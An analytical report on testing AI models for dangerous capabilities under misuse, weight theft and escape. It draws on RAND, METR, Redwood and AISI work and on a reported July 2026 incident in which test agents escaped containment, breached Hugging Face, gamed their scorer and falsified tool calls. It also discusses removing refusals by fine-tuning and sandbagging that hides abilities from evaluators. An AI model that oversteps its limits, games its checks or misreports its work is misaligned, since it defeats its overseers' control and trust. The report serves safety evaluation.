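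This lag runs from the closed model's release, and withdrawing the model doesn't restart it. Suppose users discover a dangerous method just after launch. A developer that tests quarterly and responds in two weeks will act after about three and a half months. If the lag is four months, attackers will have an open model of similar ability about two weeks later, and the new method may well work on that too. With the longer lag for hacking, the withdrawal would deny them the ability for about three months. On any of these estimates, a developer that tests annually and takes three months to respond would act long after open models had caught up.

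Withdrawing a model could even make misuse harder to detect. An attacker who moves to an open model no longer leaves records with the developer, and nobody can ban him or update the filters on the model he uses. If an equally capable open model is already available, keeping the closed service running with tighter safeguards may be better than turning it off.

None of this justifies a smaller buffer at launch. The developer's precautions have the greatest effect in the first months, because the closed service may then be the only place where an attacker can get the new ability. A four-month delay is also worth much more if defenders use it to repair flaws in critical software. Clymer and colleagues mention using AI to find and repair such flaws, which reduces the damage from a successful attack whichever model the attacker uses.

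## Theft and leaks: testing for an attacker who holds the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't correct it. A capability test for this threat therefore has to estimate how capable other people could make the model over several years.

### What a thief gains

An attacker who has a copy of the weights is immediately free of filters and monitoring, because these are separate programs on the developer's servers. The research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that to run the model, a thief then needs only computing power and knowledge of the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of the time, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Training a comparable model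 would cost far more. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A thief gets the model's refusals, because the developer trained them into the weights, but he can remove them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried this on Meta's Llama 3 models for *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. It removed the refusals by fine-tuning and, separately, by suppressing the internal signals associated with refusing. It scored each model by multiplying its accuracy on hazardous chemistry questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The gap in score between the versions with and without refusals widened as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Multiple-choice chemistry questions are weak evidence of the ability to build a weapon, but the pattern suggests that a test with refusals in place becomes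 a worse guide to the consequences of theft as models improve.

Unlike a customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the thief can use any training examples. He can teach the model more about the dangerous subject, train it to use tools that the developer never connected, and keep trying until his money runs out.

The attacker also has no deadline. If researchers publish a better scaffold or training method in three years, he can apply it to the old copy. He can also train the copy on answers from newer models, even if those models have safeguards.

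### What the test has to cover

A thief can retrain the model, so testers have to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Testing a helpful-only version is not enough, just as it isn't for customers who can fine-tune. The testers should be about as good at fine-tuning as the likely holder of a stolen copy. If they are much worse, the elicitation gap will be large and its size unknown.

The person who ends up holding the weights may not be the person who took them. A criminal who can't fine-tune a model can sell it to somebody who can, and a leaker can post it online for everyone. Testers should therefore base their comparison on who could end up with a copy.

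An attacker who holds the weights has no time limit, so the buffer has to cover years of improvement. The table extends the earlier example of a stolen copy and gives the highest measured task length that would pass, assuming a threshold of 16 hours, an elicitation gap of 2× and a measurement error of 1.5×.

| Growth per year | Counting 1 year | Counting 3 years | Counting 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
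| 1.2× | 4.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 1.5× | 3.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| 3× | 1.8 hours | 12 minutes | about 1 minute |

The difference between the slowest and fastest growth rates changes the permitted score by a factor of 2.5 over one year and almost 100 over five years.

If the developer counted future growth indefinitely, every model would eventually fail, so it has to choose a cutoff. The most defensible cutoff is when the likely holder could get an equally capable model without stealing it. Open models trail the best closed ones by perhaps four to eight months, which would make the period short. But a developer that counts only those months is relying on other companies to keep publishing strong models. It would also be counting only the extra harm from the theft. If open models have crossed the threshold by then, the danger exists anyway, so the stolen copy adds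 less to it. A developer that uses such a short period should at least have to defend it for the particular ability being tested.

### Forecasting years of improvement

In 2024, forecasters writing for SaferAI, which works on risk assessment, tried to estimate how fast these gains accumulate. They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to look for a trend in compute-equivalent gain over time. They argue that any assessment of a stolen, leaked or published model should count later enhancements.

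They called the resulting rates "very rough". They mainly concluded that the data were insufficient and that somebody needed to run experiments. They particularly wanted to know how well different enhancements combine. They also wanted tests of dangerous abilities, because a gain on an average task may not carry over to those abilities.

How enhancements combine can change the answer considerably. Suppose a new method appears every year, and each would make the original model 50% more capable if used alone. If the gains multiply, the copy is 3.4 times as capable after three years. If each method adds only half as much as the one before (50%, then 25%, then 12.5%), the copy is 2.1 times as capable, and the highest passing score in the example rises from 1.6 hours to 2.5.

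Gains from new elicitation methods may slow, because the stolen copy has a fixed size and each method leaves less unused ability for the next one to find. But a thief with enough computing power can keep training the model, which adds new ability as well as drawing out what is already there. The cost of that training may fall, and AI agents may take over some of the work. A developer can't get a numerical estimate from these considerations.

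Researchers could get one by taking an open-weight model from three years ago, applying the best current methods to it, and comparing the result with what testers got out of it at the time. They would have to separate the gains from new methods from the gains from borrowing newer models' answers, though a thief would use both. Until such results exist for dangerous tasks, a developer should show how its conclusion changes across a range of growth rates, as the table does.

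### Who could steal the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and described the security a developer would need against each. The classes describe the attackers' skill and resources for breaking in. The last column of the table adds a rough judgment of how well the same attackers could elicit a model's abilities.

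| Class | Typical attackers | Likely skill at elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Public tools for removing refusals |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Public fine-tuning methods and a small budget |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Anything from public tools to the developer's own expertise |
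| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run over 100 times a year | A professional team with a large budget |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in a handful of top-priority operations | A team comparable to a leading AI company's |

An attacker who is less able to steal a model can be better able to improve it, and insiders are the clearest case. RAND ranks disgruntled employees below intelligence agencies because employees have fewer ways of breaking in. But an employee who worked on a model's training may know more about how to improve it than anyone at an agency. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but RAND's second level of security does not cover them.

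Better security makes theft less likely, but the thieves who still succeed will be more capable on average. Suppose criminals and insiders have a 5% chance of stealing a model in a given year, and states also have a 5% chance. If better security cuts the first figure to 0.5% and leaves the second unchanged, the total chance of theft falls from about 10% to about 5.5%, but states now account for roughly nine in ten thefts instead of half. So if a theft does happen, the elicitation gap is likely to be larger.

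This is no argument for weak security, because RAND's classes are cumulative, so a system that amateurs can enter is also open to states. A developer that tests against the worst plausible thief therefore has to assume the same one whether its security is weak or strong, though with better security it should expect him less often.

In 2024, RAND judged that protection against OC5, its category for top-priority state operations, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed sharply about the most capable attackers. Some thought that the measures RAND recommended against criminals and insiders would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

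But the best-resourced thieves may also gain the least. A state with enough chips, money and researchers could train its own model, so theft would only save it time. If the state needed a year to catch up, the developer would have to count one year of growth instead of three. With an elicitation gap of 3× and growth of 1.5× a year, the highest passing score would be about 2.4 hours. For a less skilled criminal group that had a gap of 2× and could never build the model, the developer would have to count all three years. That would lower the highest passing score to 1.6 hours, so the criminal group would require the larger buffer.

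This argument is weaker if capable builders have a use for other people's models, and there is evidence that they do. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six AI firms based in China ran large campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require the weights. If the agencies are right, firms that already built models still thought copying from better ones was worth a great deal of effort.

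A state might also pass its copy to an ally or lose it to another thief. It might steal know-how along with the weights, and a thief who also has the developer's training methods could continue the developer's work on the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can convey some of it.

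On balance, a developer should first test for an attacker who can do serious fine-tuning but can't build the model himself. The weights give him an ability he would otherwise lack for years, and a company's red team can realistically imitate him. Against states, a developer will usually have to rely on security, because neither its red team nor its growth forecast can support a confident upper bound on what a state could do with the model.

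### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a language model from Meta, leaked in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024.

News searches found no confirmed theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026, but that is only weak evidence that none took place. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about.

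Thieves and intruders have taken things other than weights. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes thousands of pages of confidential information about AI, taken for the benefit of China, but doesn't mention weights.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports several more cases. In 2023, a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. OpenAI says this repository does not contain its weights. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI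 engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Later that month, the start-up Cathedral Systems claimed to have entered Anthropic's systems and seen staff discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

Three researchers at Hacktron, using a commercially available model, apparently got as far as a leading company's code. In 2024, before attackers had such help, RAND estimated what each class of attacker could do, so the lower classes may now be more dangerous than its table implies.

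### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested for an attacker who could fine-tune a model but not build one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers made the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Their study is still the fullest published test of this kind, although newer models have long since surpassed the ones it involved.

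The researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. To imitate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own most effective methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. Few such attackers would have better methods.

They started by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with some adjustment it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web as it reasoned, and gave it specialist questions as well as laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles like those in hacking competitions.

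Fine-tuning had a large effect on some biology tests. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though part of its training targeted that skill.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level in both fields. It beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other internal biology tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, when R1 had a web browser.

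The training made little difference in hacking. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but no extra method added more than four percentage points.

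Unlimited retries would have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk discovery long before the 367th.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much in hacking, because the original model never refused those tasks and the fine-tuned model rarely used the browser. The fine-tuned model failed mostly at general skills, such as managing time and persisting with a promising approach, which OpenAI had already trained extensively. This fits METR's older results with GPT-4, where further work after OpenAI's own training added little.

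An attacker might still do better than the team. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were small and their scaffolds simple. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's original training data, and an attacker could restore what it removed. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained on all of the material, so restoring it might not bring a quick gain.

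OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so might add slightly to the biological abilities already available but would not significantly advance them. The comparison with other open models may overstate what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models in the same way.

The study gives a good estimate of the elicitation gap in 2025, but it doesn't estimate how much later methods would add. The fine-tuned model roughly equals o3 on some biology tests, so its buffer is only about as large as the gap between o3 and the High threshold. That buffer was probably small, because OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The case for release therefore depends more on the fact that similar open models exist than on a buffer large enough for years of improvement.

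### METR's review

METR reviewed the method before the release and published its account in October 2025. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and did not change its conclusions.

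METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR counted eight, probably because it considers one of the six urgent recommendations only partly addressed.

Several changes improved the elicitation. OpenAI added the laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data because METR wanted material closer to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find such errors. It also corrected problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of ProtocolQA, and reran every model. It described its assumed attacker, published results on the effect of extra computation, and showed separate scores for a version of the model with only its refusals removed. Those scores show how much of the improvement came from compliance and how much from new ability.

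METR cared about ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests METR considered. A model's result on this one test could therefore strongly affect whether OpenAI classed the model as High.

OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for the High level. It replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can see how the fine-tuned model scored but not how far it was from the thresholds, so they can't check the size of the buffer.

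METR also notes that its review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result. A malicious user could start from that version without paying for the retraining. This is one way years of improvement could reach people who could never have produced it themselves.

### How publication differs from theft

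Publishing a model's weights creates much the same technical problem as having them stolen. The gpt-oss study is therefore the closest published guide to testing for theft, but a developer should not copy all of its reasoning.

Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to marginal harm, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. This is reasonable for an open model when similar ones are available. A stolen frontier model may have no open equivalent, in which case its marginal harm is much larger. Even for open models, they warn against considering marginal harm alone, because a series of small increases could make open models dangerous without any single release seeming responsible.

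Publishing a model's weights also has benefits that theft lacks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Safeguards on closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked some of the work, so Hugging Face used open models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that open models help defenders find and repair flaws. A secret theft gives the attacker an advantage that defenders don't share and may not know about.

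More people can also improve a model if its weights are published than if a thief keeps them secret. After publication, thousands of users can share their modified versions, and an attacker can download the best one. A thief who keeps his copy secret can use published methods but has to apply them himself, so his copy may improve more slowly unless he is very well resourced or the copy leaks.

The developer also chooses which version to publish and can finish testing it first. It doesn't choose what a thief takes or when.

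### Exposure before release

A thief can take a model as soon as its weights exist, so the requirements for elicitation and buffers begin during training. METR compares training with public release and internal use, which a developer can reverse. Ending public access stops misuse by outside users, and ending internal use removes its risks. Stopping training does not remove the risk of theft, because the developer still has the weights trained so far. Deleting every copy would remove that risk if nobody had already taken one.

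Suppose a model crosses a dangerous threshold in March, while still in training, and its developer first tests it seriously in August, a month before release. A thief would have had five months to steal the model while it had only ordinary security. METR therefore recommends that developers, at a minimum, test models before widespread internal use, try to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid building models they can't adequately protect.

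An unfinished model may look much weaker in tests than what a thief could make of it. In METR's experiment, raw GPT-4 did far worse than the version with OpenAI's post-training, but a thief who took a raw model could do some of that post-training himself. Testers should give an unfinished model at least a quick version of the missing training before they score it, or include the difference in their estimate of the elicitation gap.

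Testing creates model versions that are attractive to thieves. A thief who steals a helpful-only version doesn't have to remove refusals, and one who steals a version that the red team has fine-tuned for a dangerous task can also skip most of the remaining work. Wallace and colleagues did not release their modified weights. A developer also has to guard or delete such versions because, as RAND points out, strong protection for the main copy doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

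Internal use increases the number of people and programs that can reach the model. Some of RAND's experts thought a developer could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests letting staff use the model through restricted interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. This reduces the risk of theft, but employees could still misuse the model from inside the company, as METR points out, and they may have access to versions with fewer safeguards than any customer would get.

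A thief can still steal a retired model for as long as the developer keeps its weights. If the theft happens five years later, the thief can use everything researchers have published since the last test. The model may be less dangerous by then because better ones are freely available, but the developer can't assume so. It should retest its stored models as methods improve, and delete those it can neither protect nor show to be harmless.

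## Escape: when the model itself may leave the developer's control

"Escape" can mean two events. In the first, an AI agent acts outside the environment its developer permits, but its weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can still shut it down. The safety buffer then has to cover the time the developer needs to notice and respond. In the second, the agent copies its weights to computers the developer doesn't control. The developer can't correct the model after that, just as it couldn't after a theft, so the buffer has to cover years of improvement in capability elicitation.

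### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

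Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

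There is no public sign that any weights left OpenAI. The agents took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI does not report that they copied weights, but does not explicitly rule it out. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether they did, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. Copying the weights would not have improved the agents' scores. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can defeat a developer's containment, but weak evidence about whether they would try to escape for good.

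OpenAI could still correct the problem. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. But OpenAI acted slowly compared with the agents. On 19 July, an alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents took control of the machine their environment ran on and created an administrator account. At Hugging Face, the agents had gone from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI had reports by 23 July that all work using that family of models had stopped, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

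OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents during a training run on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to agents using a message board, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

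Testing every three months and responding in two weeks may be fast enough for many kinds of misuse, but agents like these can do their damage within a day. OpenAI now wants its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate with hindsight, so the monitoring may do less well against behaviour OpenAI has not seen.

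The incident also shows that an ordinary capability test of a single agent can understate what many agents achieve together. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. A developer that plans to run thousands of agents at once has to test them in groups or allow for cooperation in its estimate of the elicitation gap.

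Elicitation also creates some of the danger it is supposed to measure. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the message board. In a later experiment, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and software from its ChatGPT product. When testers remove safeguards to imitate a human attacker, they can still expect the model to stay where it is. To study escape, they need containment strong enough to hold the model at its most capable, before they know how capable that is.

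The two kinds of escape could also overlap. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) predicts that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a covert "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, in which copies keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge and might interfere with the systems meant to find them. The weights would not have left, but the developer could not switch off copies it didn't know about. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, so Cotra is extrapolating from their abilities to a goal they did not show. Still, OpenAI was late to discover one more running version, which suggests that a developer can lose track of its models even when none of them is hiding.

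### What elicitation has to establish

To test for escape, the tester has to find an upper limit on what the model would do by itself, even if the model does worse in the test than it would elsewhere. Something in real use, such as a sign that the test is over, could bring out dangerous behaviour that the test did not. Redwood Research calls this kind of testing generalization-bounding elicitation. Testing for misuse is human-bounding elicitation, in which the tester stands in for a human attacker who is trying to use the model as a tool.

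Testers cannot trust such a model to show the worst it would do when asked, so they construct a substitute at least as dangerous as the real model could be and test that. In Redwood's example, a model writes code for its developer and might secretly insert flaws. Red-teamers prompt the model to insert as many flaws as it can while the usual monitoring is running, then use the result to make a conservative estimate of how many could get through over a whole deployment. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on whether the model would insert flaws without being prompted.

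For escape, the equivalent test would direct a model to try to get its weights out of a copy of the developer's actual systems. The result would depend on the developer's security as well as the model, since a model that can't get out of one company's network might easily get out of another's. A threshold for this danger therefore can't be based on the model alone.

The substitute is only a valid upper limit if it performs at its best. Redwood lists three reasons why it might not, even after training to be helpful:

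- It may sandbag to appear safer than it is.
- It may have a remaining aversion to harmful tasks.
- It may imitate people. Asked to fool a detector that reads its internal signals, it might write what a person would write in reply, and never work out how to do the task.

Training a helpful-only model probably removes the aversion to harm, since that aversion would show up on any dangerous task in the training data. Sandbagging is harder to remove because a model could confine it to the few tests that matter most. A developer that relies on prompting a helpful-only model therefore has to either argue separately that sandbagging is unlikely or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

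### When fine-tuning removes sandbagging

Redwood's argument that fine-tuning on one set of tasks removes sandbagging on another depends on three conditions:

1. A model that would hold back on the measured tasks also holds back on the training tasks.
2. The training gives held-back performance a worse score than full performance.
3. When it does, the training actually removes the habit.

The first condition fails most easily when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to the training set and five to the measured set. If the model sandbags only on secretly cooperating with other copies of itself, and that task falls in the measured set, the model is never trained on the task it sandbags. With thousands of tasks, similar ones would probably appear in both sets, but nobody has thousands of realistic escape tasks.

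Testers may also make the two sets different on purpose, because training on the task they want to measure may teach the model a skill it did not have. Redwood thinks that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever a certain date appeared in its prompt. But the more the sets differ, the easier it is for a model to behave well on one and hold back on the other.

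Training on human demonstrations can also fail in a subtler way. A model may be able to distinguish its own text from other people's, because it can recognise words it was unlikely to choose. It could then imitate the demonstrations during training and go back to sandbagging when it writes its own answers in the test. Redwood suggests inserting human corrections into the model's own writing at irregular points, so that it cannot predict whose words come next. Testers can also use reinforcement learning, so that the model trains on its own attempts.

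The second condition requires a person or program that can recognise full performance. This is fairly easy for hacking, where an attack either works or fails. It is much harder for a task such as hiding messages in ordinary text, because the model may know methods that its graders would never think of. Human demonstrations have the same weakness. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model that copied the humans might do worse than it could.

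Even automatic scoring can reward the wrong thing. OpenAI found that an agent being trained to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. If this happens during elicitation, the score no longer measures the intended skill, and the testers have taught the model to break out of its environment.

There are good reasons to expect the third condition to hold. Deciding to underperform is a simple habit, much like refusing requests, and training on a few examples is enough to remove refusals. If a model loses marks because it reasons that it should look weak, training can raise its score just by suppressing that reasoning. But a model that sandbags on only one task in a thousand loses so few marks that training may not remove the habit, and the ability to do that one task may be enough for the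 model to escape.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to bring out an ability because of exploration hacking. A model is only rewarded for strategies it tries, so it can keep an ability hidden by never using it in training. Redwood thinks that testers who can think of the strategy themselves can often deal with this by telling the model to try it and checking that it does so competently. Redwood also considers gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with training to keep its goals from being changed, but this would take far more self-knowledge than the simpler failures. Redwood worries more about mundane problems, such as having too few demonstrations.

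### Experiments with models that hide abilities

Researchers have tested these arguments on models built to underperform, including password-locked models of the kind METR recommends for checking a red team.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Training on one locked skill often unlocked others, even those with a different password. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases where the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which testers probably won't have for a model that is better than they are. The study is now mainly of historical interest because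 its models were small and weak by current standards.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a more robust lock, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent. Prompting alone recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on programming tasks. The programming result is more relevant to escape, because escape requires long practical work.

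In a study AISI published in December 2025, one team prepared five models, some of which held back (sandbagged) under certain conditions. A second team, which was not told which models these were, could not reliably identify them. Tests based only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model. Methods that read the models' internal signals were more promising but could also be fooled. Training worked much better. A single correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance.

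The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a serious problem for catching deceptive models, but it matters less for a safety buffer, because the developer needs to know how capable the model can be and can use the higher score whatever caused it.

All three studies support fine-tuning over prompting, but they share a limitation that Redwood identifies. Researchers deliberately made these models underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might do it in a way that is harder to train away. Researchers have recovered hidden skills from models with several different kinds of lock, which reduces this worry. Two other problems are harder to solve. A model might sandbag during the test of sandbagging, and researchers can only lock an ability they have already seen, so they can't check whether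 their techniques would recover one that no one has ever drawn out.

### Why a larger buffer is not enough

Developers can roughly estimate the size of an ordinary elicitation gap because its causes, such as poor prompts or weak tools, don't depend on where the developer sets its limit. But a sandbagging model may choose its score based on that limit.

Suppose the threshold is a task length of 16 hours and the developer uses a total buffer of 2×, so it accepts any score below 8 hours. A model that can do 20-hour tasks can pass by scoring 7 hours. If the developer doubles the buffer to 4×, it accepts only scores below 4 hours, but the model can still pass by scoring 3.5 hours. A larger buffer forces the model to hide more of its ability, which may make the concealment easier to notice, but no fixed multiple guarantees that the true ability is below the threshold.

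It is better to treat concealment as a separate probability. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is over the threshold, and its ordinary buffer leaves a 0.5% chance. Suppose it also believes there is a one in five chance that its new model is over the threshold, and a one in ten chance that such a model would hide this successfully from an ordinary test. That adds 2%, whatever the size of the buffer. To get back to 1%, the developer needs evidence that would rule out three-quarters of these cases. (These numbers are only illustrative, and a developer would struggle to justify its own.)

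A safety case for escape needs an argument that the model is not hiding ability, or that fine-tuning would have exposed any hidden ability. The usual buffer is meaningless without that argument. Once the developer has made it, they can adjust the elicited score for measurement error and growth as usual.

### Whether concealment leaves traces

Redwood gives a reason why this extra argument may be manageable. If models have improved along a smooth curve as they grew larger, a model that suddenly falls below the curve looks suspicious. So does a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones, since models tend to do better on easy questions. A model that sandbags on a few tasks creates this kind of anomaly. One that sandbags on many tasks has to keep underperforming despite the efforts of all the engineers trying to make it more useful.

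The trends are often too uncertain to reveal that a model is hiding a moderate share of its ability. AISI's two estimates of the growth in hacking ability, made three months apart, imply increases of 2.8× and 5.9× over a year. After a year on the faster trend, a model could hide half its ability and still appear to be on the slower one.

AISI's sandbagging study is a more direct test of the capability profile, and the result is discouraging. A model that imitates a weaker one will consistently fail hard questions and pass easy ones, so its profile looks normal. But people had trained the models in that study to do this. A model that sandbagged on its own would have to work out how a weaker model would perform on every task, and its first attempts might be clumsy.

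The argument is also stronger for some abilities than for others. Developers constantly measure programming and hacking, and customers pay for them, so people would notice a sudden weakness. But nobody has a good idea how well a model should be able to disguise its internal signals or evade a monitor. An escaping model would need these abilities, and Redwood acknowledges that a model might conceal them without anyone noticing.

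Redwood's essay also argued that targeted sandbagging was unlikely because models at the time could barely reason about deception. The July 2026 incident has weakened that argument. The agents reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them and researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though the ones they noticed were small and obvious tests. The falsification was meant to make the agents look more successful than they were, while sandbagging is meant to make a model look less capable than it is, but both require a model to understand how its testers will interpret the evidence.

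The same transcripts contain the best evidence that concealment can leave traces, because the agents openly discussed their deception in their written reasoning. Reading this reasoning during capability tests gives a developer a much more direct check on sandbagging than a trend line does. The developer should not rely on this check alone. Later models may reason less openly, and training a model to avoid suspicious statements could teach it to omit them without changing its behavior.

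### What an escaped model would need

Copying the weights is only one part of a lasting escape. AISI divides self-replication into obtaining the weights, running them on other computers, acquiring money and computing power, and avoiding shutdown. Models' success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests used simplified versions of the individual steps in controlled settings, so these rates do not measure the chance of a real escape. When AISI published the tests in 2025, models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple protections, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

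The July agents had some of the remaining skills. They found other people's exposed credentials, used accounts on outside services as relays and storage, and kept an operation going for days. But their inference ran on OpenAI's chips, and OpenAI does not report that any agent tried to run a copy of its model on the servers it had broken into.

An escaped model would have to find that computing power elsewhere. Buying it requires money and an account that passes the provider's checks. The model could steal it instead, but a large model occupies many expensive chips, and their owner may notice. It could also persuade a person to help. The cost depends on how much the model tries to do. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits in six days to analyse the incident with GPT-5.6 Sol. This commercial price would overstate the cost of running the chips alone, but it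 suggests that hundreds of busy agents would be much harder to support in secret than a single copy.

As with jailbreaks, the risk depends heavily on how many times the model can try. Suppose an escape requires four separate steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each one. It would complete all four about 13% of the time, but over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 75%. A developer that caught the first attempt could prevent the other nine. With more than a thousand agents running at once and a response that takes hours, there may be many attempts before anyone intervenes. The developer can limit the number of attempts only if its monitoring works while the weights are still under its control.

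## What company frameworks and regulators require

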